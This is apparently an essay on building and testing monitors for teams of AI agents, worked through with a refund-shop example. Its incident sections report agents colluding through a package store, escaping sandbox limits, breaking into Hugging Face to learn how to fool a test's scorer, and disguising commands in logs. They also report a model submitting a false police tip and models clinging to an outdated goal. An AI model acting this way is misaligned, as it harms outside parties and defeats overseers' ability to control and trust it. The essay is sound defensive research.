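DelegateGuard is valuable because an agent can't use persuasion to get around a missing permission. But the program only compares purpose labels and doesn't judge whether an action achieves its purpose, so an agent with a grant for "refunds/closing" could still empty the queue by sending questions. Most of the protection therefore comes from the limits on data and destinations. The labels also follow the delegation hierarchy, where each grant has one parent, so they can't show that checking a claim affects all four of the shop's purposes.

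### A supervisor that can make things worse

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong et al., 2026) presents a supervisor that intervenes during a task. In one example, a team's verifier keeps rejecting correct answers. The verifier is doing its own job by accepting only answers it is sure of, but it prevents the team from doing the larger one. A check against each agent's role would miss this kind of drift from purpose.

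The supervisor is a language model that runs two checks, the second of which takes more compute. In the first, the model answers whether it should intervene, and the program computes a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A high score usually triggers the second check, where the model reasons about the situation and writes advice or sends the work back. Shen and colleagues trained both checks by trying different interventions at the same point in a task and comparing the final results.

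The supervisor was tested on search questions with a team of five roles. Without supervision, the team's answers averaged 42.49 on a scale from 0 to 100 for how well they matched the correct answers.

| Supervisor | When it intervened | Change in score | Agent turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | – | 9.2 |
| Untrained | About a quarter of turns | −1.04 | 13.5 |
| Untrained | Every handover | −7.14 | 24.1 |
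| Trained | About a quarter of turns | +3.90 | 10.4 |
| Trained | Every handover | +5.34 | 11.9 |

An untrained supervisor made the team slower and less accurate, and more supervision made its performance even worse. Training reversed this on average, but the trained supervisor still lowered scores on two of the three sets of simple questions. The agents and the supervisor were small models, so a stronger model might not need the training. Even so, the result is a reason not to ask just any available model to watch and advise a team.

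Training the supervisor also depended on questions with known answers. The refund shop could use old claims that people had decided carefully, but those wouldn't prepare the supervisor for a new kind of failure. The supervisor receives the overall goal and the messages between agents, but nothing like the middle levels of a hierarchy to connect them.

A simpler alternative is to compare the finished work with the original request. *ScopeAct* (2026) does this for agents that operate a phone. One model divides the instruction into subgoals, another carries them out, and the first then checks the state of the phone against the original instruction. Meiklejohn reports that, in a study by Cemri and colleagues, adding a check of the high-level objective gave a 15.6% improvement. Anyone proposing a full hierarchy should have to show that it outperforms this much simpler check. It might do so for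 refunds, because a final review comes too late to stop a payment.

### Summaries and goal graphs

Some harm becomes visible only across many actions. A single click on a website, for example, may be an ordinary test or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe Anthropic's method for this problem. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can see patterns of use. They present the method as early research.

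This hierarchy goes from parts to wholes. A summary of 500 messages from the refund team might usefully mention that agents asked customers an unusual number of questions, but it wouldn't compare that with the number of decisions unless someone had asked for it. Similarly, *A²E* (2026), an auditing tool, records where each activity belongs in the execution of a task, so an auditor can find out which step an action was part of but not what the step was for.

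The proposal most like a means-ends hierarchy is in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026), which argues that AI systems should store people's goals in a graph. "Why" links lead to broader goals and "how" links to narrower ones. One activity can serve several goals, and one goal can have several means. The graph also records whether a person stated a goal or a model inferred it, and whether the goal is still active.

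This hierarchy has the links that the Task Shield and DelegateGuard lack. It doesn't have the constraints that would show whether the goals are being met, and its lower levels contain narrower goals instead of tools and their abilities and limits. Molinaro and colleagues haven't tested it, and they point out that storing a goal doesn't guarantee that an AI system will act on it. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) found that shared goals can help agents cooperate in a cooking game, but its agent used a list of subtasks to choose its next move and didn't monitor anyone.

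### A monitor for three levels of agents

The refund shop could combine these parts. Suppose its orchestrator delegates to agents for sorting, checking, paying and closing, and each of those agents passes batches of claims to helpers. The design below is an untested sketch.

The monitor stores the means-ends hierarchy, with a source and a tolerance for each constraint. For each agent, it also stores the function the agent serves, the quantity it is trying to change, its access key and which agent created it. Only the owner can edit the purposes and constraints. The monitor must keep all of this outside the agents' working text, because agents compress that text during long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes how compression can silently remove the rules the agents were supposed to follow.

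| When | What a program checks | What a language model reviews | What triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent delegates work | The function exists; the permissions fit inside the parent's; the target belongs to that function | Whether someone could meet the instruction exactly and still fail a purpose | A target from outside the function, or a purpose that no agent covers |
| An agent calls a tool | The permission is active; a locked approval matches the payment | Unusual calls and a random sample of ordinary ones | A failed condition, or likely harm to another purpose |
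| Every hour | Balances of money and claims; records opened per claim; progress on each purpose | A random sample of finished decisions | A mismatch that outlasts its tolerance, or a wrong decision |

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) identifies a gap in delegation: one agent chooses how to divide the work and another carries it out, but neither checks whether the division satisfies the original goal. The check at delegation fills this gap. In the shop, the number of open requests isn't one of the targets for deciding claims, so the program would raise an alarm before the closing agent acts.

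If the orchestrator had described the target as "claims decided", that check would miss the problem, and the individual questions to customers would probably pass too. The hourly check would then find the first claims that closed without a decision. By then, the agent might have sent several hundred questions, but the shop could still reopen the closed claims and pay the customers.

The monitor's response should depend on how certain the evidence is. A program can block a payment that has no approval, since there is little to interpret. If a balance fails, the monitor should pause the functions involved. When only a language model flags an action, the monitor should hold the action if it would be hard to reverse, and otherwise add it to a list for the owner. The monitor shouldn't give the agents advice, because the untrained supervisor did badly.

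The cost depends mostly on how many tool calls a model has to review. *The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022) considers having a person check every subgoal an agent forms and looks for a more efficient approach, but a suitable metric is hard to construct. The hierarchy provides a rough one, so the model can concentrate on calls that move money, send out data, change permissions or close a claim in an unusual way.

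Suppose the 4,000 claims take 48,000 tool calls and 200 delegations. The model reviews every delegation, the 2% of tool calls that are unusual, a random 1% of all tool calls, and 300 finished decisions. That is 200 + 960 + 480 + 300 = 1,940 model calls, compared with 48,000 to review every tool call once. If the model wrongly objects to 5% of what it reviews, it raises about 97 false objections with selective review and 2,400 when it reviews every tool call. An owner could look through 97 in a few hours. These figures are assumptions, and the share of unusual calls could be much higher in a team that writes its own code.

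### What counts as a valid claim?

A program can compare two sums of money, but it can't settle what "pay valid claims" means. If a customer dropped a lamp while unpacking it, one model may classify the claim as valid and another as invalid. Each could then flag the other for drifting from the purpose.

The owner can reduce the problem with written criteria and examples of decided claims. Clearer instructions helped in the trading experiments, where the apparent drift was partly due to unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did not follow its goal perfectly until the instructions explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held, and then it did so consistently.

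Criteria will never cover every lamp, so the monitor also needs a way to handle disagreement. It could have two different models judge a sample of claims and send those they disagree about to the owner, whose answers become new examples. Molinaro and colleagues similarly recommend asking for clarification when two plausible readings would lead to substantially different actions. Both models may share a wrong reading, so the owner should also decide some claims on which they agree.

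More precise criteria carry their own risk, since the original trouble came from a precise one, "No open requests by Friday." The monitor should therefore keep each criterion linked to its purpose and never treat meeting the criterion as proof that the purpose was achieved. Some ambiguity will remain, but a monitor can still be useful if its judgments are uncertain for a few lamps and reliable for 48 duplicate payments.

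### A reason for every action

A language model can produce a believable reason for almost anything. If the monitor asks why the closing agent is sending so many questions, the agent can reply that more evidence leads to better decisions. This is true in general, and a second model may well accept it. I expect any upward check that relies on such explanations to become a test of how well agents write.

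The monitor can require a prediction as well as an explanation. The agent states which quantity its action should change, by how much and by when, and a program compares this with the result. Suppose the agent sends questions to 20 customers and predicts that 80% will reply within two days, but only five do. If the prediction were right, the chance of five or fewer replies would be less than one in a million. The monitor can therefore reject the explanation without judging how convincing it sounds.

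This works only if the agent has to wait for the first results before sending the rest. Otherwise it could send several hundred questions on Wednesday, and all of those claims could close by Friday. Waiting slows down honest agents too, so the rule makes sense for new kinds of action and large batches, but not for every email. An agent could also set its predictions low so that they are easy to meet. But if it predicts that only a quarter of customers will reply, then by its own estimate the questions are a poor way to decide claims.

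Predictions don't help with harm that is immediate and permanent, such as sending customer data to a stranger. For those actions, the monitor should rely on permissions, as DelegateGuard does, so that no explanation can change its decision. Slow, indirect harm is the hardest case. If careless refusals make customers leave the shop over the following year, predictions about this week's claims won't show it.

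### When the plan changes

The hierarchy describes the team at one moment, and the orchestrator may reorganise the work an hour later. A monitor that relies on an outdated hierarchy can raise alarms about sensible actions, so the owner learns to ignore it. It can also miss new ways the agents could cause harm.

New agents are easier to handle than new tools, because they can't get an access key without an entry in the monitor. The monitor can restrict a new tool to test data until someone has worked out its unused abilities. The share of actions that match nothing in the hierarchy is also a useful measure. If it rises from 1% to 10% in a day, the hierarchy probably needs revising, whether or not the agents have done anything wrong.

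Owners change purposes less often, but when they do, agents can keep pursuing the old ones. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote their instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A monitor with the new purpose would have detected this at once. When a monitor finds a mismatch, the owner therefore has to find out whether the agents or the hierarchy is out of date.

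Some changes produce no mismatch. If an update to the claims software shortens the closing rule from two days to one, every agent may behave as before while more customers lose their claims. The hourly balance would catch that, because it counts claims that leave without a decision, whatever the rule behind them. It wouldn't catch a new law that gives customers another month to complain, because the shop's records would look the same. Someone has to read the law and add it to the hierarchy.

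## Testing a monitor before relying on it

The monitor sketched for the refund shop catches the queue trick, but its designer already knew about the trick. Before relying on such a monitor, the owner should test it on faults that the designer didn't choose.

The easiest test uses a past incident. An analyst writes the hierarchy using only what people knew the day before the incident, then works out which constraint broke first, at which level, and whether anything was measuring it. Two incidents from July 2026 are good candidates because the companies involved published accounts of them.

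### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

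Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task, but they believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended weakness. They broke into another company to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up.

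An analyst could have given this test two purposes, to measure one ability and to avoid harming anyone outside the test. The constraints below follow from those purposes. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The "package store" is a shared service from which agents installed software.

| Constraint | Level | First known break | What OpenAI reports noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
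| Every task has an intended solution, so the score reflects ability | Functional purpose | Before any agent started | The number of unsolved tasks, in its later investigation |
| Separate agents exchange no information | Abstract function | 12 May | An internal team saw messages around 26 May |
| Agents reach the internet only by approved routes | Abstract function | 26 May | The same team saw forbidden access |
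| Agents take software from the package store but leave nothing there | Generalized function | 20 April | No alert at the time |
| Only staff can administer the package store | Physical function | 26 June | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July |

The first constraint to break was at the top of the hierarchy. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and METR reports that the test's creators think 30–40% of those are impossible. An agent with an impossible task has a strong reason to look for a way to cheat. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Still, any hard test has unsolved tasks, and proving that one is impossible takes a lot of work, so OpenAI might reasonably have gone ahead with the test anyway.

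If we count only the agents' actions, the first break came on 20 April, when one of them left a file in the package store, almost twelve weeks before the break-in on 11 July.

Better constraints alone might not have prevented the attack. After the alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the second alert, OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. With a hierarchy, the on-call staff might have seen that the message board threatened both purposes of the test, but they would still have had to decide to stop the run. The account of who noticed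 what comes from OpenAI, because METR's investigation didn't cover the company's safeguards.

### A false tip to the police

The other incident involved one model and a much smaller failure. On 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was following Anthropic's instructions to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

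The tip went to spam, and the police didn't investigate it. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

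The model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Like other lists of foreseen events, this one had a gap. An analyst who asks why each ban exists mostly finds one purpose, to avoid affecting people outside the test. Asking how else a web page could affect someone then leads fairly quickly to forms that a person will read.

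The broken constraint is at the level of abstract function: no false information should leave the test and reach someone who might act on it. The log contained the evidence, but for ten weeks nobody compared it with that constraint. Automating this comparison is difficult because a search box is also a form. A program that flagged every form submission would make the police tip hard to find among ordinary searches, so the monitor would also have to judge who would read each submission.

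### Guarding against hindsight

An analyst who already knows what happened in an incident can easily find the right constraint. To make the test fairer, the analyst should work only from documents written before the incident and preferably know nothing about it. The analyst should then freeze the hierarchy and run its checks on ordinary weeks as well. A check that would have caught the agents on 20 April is much less impressive if it would also have raised fifty false alarms that month.

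OpenAI reports that its current monitor, which reads models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company expanded this monitoring in response to the incident, so the incident isn't an independent test of it. The claim would also be more informative if OpenAI reported how many alerts the same monitor raises on harmless runs.

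Retrospective tests can use only the incidents that somebody has found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts. When Anthropic checked those in August, it found a fourth case from January.

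### Planting faults on purpose

The owner of the refund shop can also create faults instead of waiting for them. This needs a copy of the shop with invented customers and no real money. Because the owner knows how many faults there are, they can count the ones the monitor misses.

METR's investigation shows why that count matters. Some of the OpenAI agents had learned to make their logs show one command while they ran another. METR used a language model to search about 1,300 transcripts for this, and the model found 96 clear cases. The researchers then found others it had missed, including one by the agent that started the main message board. They concluded that the true number was somewhat higher but couldn't measure by how much. If they had added fifty altered transcripts of their own, they could have estimated the share the search missed.

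The designer of the hierarchy should write only half the faults, and someone who knows refund work but has never seen the hierarchy should write the rest. Otherwise, the test has the same limitation as the scenarios at Halden, where the events were new to the operators but not to the experimenters.

| Level | A fault the designer foresaw | A fault from someone who hasn't seen the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
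| Functional purpose | Agents refuse valid claims to save money | Agents pay valid claims so late that customers can't pay their rent |
| Abstract function | The shop sends more money than it approved | Two customers get each other's refunds, so the totals match |
| Generalized function | An agent pays before anyone checks the claim | An agent explains a refusal in a language the customer can't read |
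| Physical function | The payment service accepts duplicates | The email tool cuts off long messages before the question |
| Physical form | The payment software uses the wrong account | One server's clock is a day fast, so claims close early |

The second writer can't design a fault for a particular level, so a third person has to sort the faults by level afterwards. A fault that doesn't fit any level is useful because it may reveal something missing from the hierarchy.

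The second column is easy to neglect after an incident. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new classifier. It blocks a model that tries to escape from a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. That was a sensible response to the break-ins the company had just found. But no one had yet noticed the false police tip in the logs, which came from a model that was supposed to be using the web.

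### What a perfect score proves

Bot Mutiny reports that after the police tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Establishing that a monitor is reliable takes more tests than one might expect.

Suppose the refund monitor catches all 30 planted faults. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 0.095, so at 95% confidence the monitor could still miss up to about one fault in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of planted faults gives roughly the same limit. To lower the limit to 1%, the monitor would have to catch all of about 300 planted faults.

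The result is even less certain for each kind of fault. If 15 of the 30 faults came from the second writer and the monitor caught them all, its true miss rate on that writer's faults could still be as high as about 18%. Each cell of the table has only three faults, so even if the monitor caught all three, its miss rate for that cell could be as high as 63%. A test this small can reveal a serious weakness but can't show that any one level is safe.

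These figures also assume that the planted faults are a random sample of the faults that will happen. No formula can correct for a kind of fault that neither writer thought of. Thirty versions of the duplicate payment don't count as thirty separate tests, since the monitor will probably catch all of them or none.

The test should include a deadline and the people who answer the alarm. Anthropic found the police tip after 72 days, which counts as detection only by the loosest standard. For a payment, the monitor has to raise the alarm before the money leaves. The owner should also let some planted faults trigger alerts to whoever is on duty, without warning them first, because on 27 June the alert worked but the run continued.

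### Does the hierarchy help?

A monitor could pass both tests because it uses a good language model, even if the hierarchy contributes nothing. To check whether the hierarchy helps, the owner can give the same model the same logs and faults but vary the information it gets about the shop.

In the first version, the model gets a plain statement of the shop's goals. The second adds the delegation tree, and the third instead adds the means-ends hierarchy. The fourth uses the same hierarchy with its links shuffled, so the payment service might be linked to the function of explaining decisions. Each entry keeps the same number of links, and each link still joins neighbouring levels, so the shuffled hierarchy looks as tidy as the original.

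| Comparison | What differs | What it means if the first does better |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy and shuffled hierarchy | Only the links | The correct links help |
| Hierarchy and delegation tree | The kind of structure and the facts in it | Purposes and constraints help more than lines of authority |
| Delegation tree and goal statement | Information about who instructed whom | Knowing the team's structure helps |
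| Shuffled hierarchy and goal statement | The lists of functions, tools and constraints | The lists help even with the wrong links |

Comparing the hierarchy only with the goal statement would be misleading. An analyst who has spent two weeks studying the shop will have found the two-day closing rule, and the model might catch the queue trick just because the hierarchy includes that rule. The shuffled version also includes the rule, so any difference in the model's results between the hierarchy and the shuffled version comes from the links.

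The shuffled links could also mislead the model, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the value of the correct links. Adding a version with no links would show whether this had happened. A capable model may instead ignore the shuffled links and guess the right ones from the names of the tools. The versions with correct and shuffled links would then do equally well, and the owner could skip drawing links for a system whose tools have such clear names.

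All versions of the monitor need the same total budget, including the text that describes the shop. A long hierarchy leaves less room for reading logs, and the test should count that drawback. The owner should also adjust the versions until they all flag the same share of harmless actions, since any monitor can catch more faults by raising more alarms.

Even then, a difference between the hierarchy and a version with shuffled links may be due to chance. Suppose that, out of 200 faults, the hierarchy catches 25 that the shuffled version misses, and the shuffled version catches 15 that the hierarchy misses. If the links made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time. Different analysts may also draw different hierarchies, so it would be better to test several than to spend the whole budget on one.

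### Nine real alarms out of 109

A monitor that does well on planted faults can still exhaust its users with false alarms. Suppose that 10 of the shop's next 10,000 actions are harmful, and that the monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will catch 9 of the 10 harmful actions but also flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only 9 of about 109 alarms, or roughly 8%, will be real.

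Better detection would barely reduce the share of alarms that are false. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions would raise 110 alarms, 100 of them false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help more, leaving about 10 false alarms and 9 real ones.

This problem doesn't show up in tests with planted faults because they contain so many faults. Given 50 harmful actions and 50 harmless ones, the same monitor would catch 45 and raise half a false alarm on average, so about 99% of its alarms would be real. The owner therefore has to measure false alarms separately, on a long stretch of ordinary work.

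The numbers at AI companies are much larger. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The search flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Many models are allowed to use the internet, so most of the 9.2 million weren't false alarms in the usual sense. But if Claude had wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have had about 92,000 cases to read.

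False alarms matter even more when each one can stop the work. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. At half an hour each, one person would need about 55 hours to check the shop's 109 alarms, and the owner would probably start dismissing them well before then.

### Combining alarms from several levels

The owner could reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when checks at two levels both flag an action. Suppose each check detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, both will flag 81% of the harmful actions and only 0.01% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 actions, about 10 of them harmful, that is about eight real alarms and one false one.

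But the two checks' errors are unlikely to be independent. If the second check wrongly flags 50% of the harmless actions that the first wrongly flagged, instead of 1%, the two will agree on about 50 false alarms. Even if the second check also flags all nine harmful actions that the first catches, only 9 of 59 alarms will be real.

This mistake is easy to make with a means-ends hierarchy because its levels look like independent sources of evidence. A late bank statement, though harmless, sets off alarms at three levels: the money sent doesn't match the bank's record, the payments have no confirmation, and customers seem not to have received their refunds. Shared data can also hide a real fault. If an agent alters the log that two checks rely on, both will miss what it did.

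Two reviewers can share a bias as well as a source. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent description. The first reviewer didn't make clear that this was malicious. METR then asked a second reviewer, which said the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

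The owner should therefore count sources instead of levels. Three alarms that all depend on the bank statement count as one, while an alarm from the bank statement and one from a person re-checking original receipts count as two. The owner can then measure from a few months of ordinary logs how often each pair of checks raises false alarms together, and use that figure instead of multiplying the separate rates. The owner can also plant faults to measure how often both checks miss the same fault.

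How much agreement to require depends on what happens if the monitor waits. If the shop can undo the action, the monitor can look for a second source before it interrupts anyone. Otherwise, a single alarm should be enough to hold the action.
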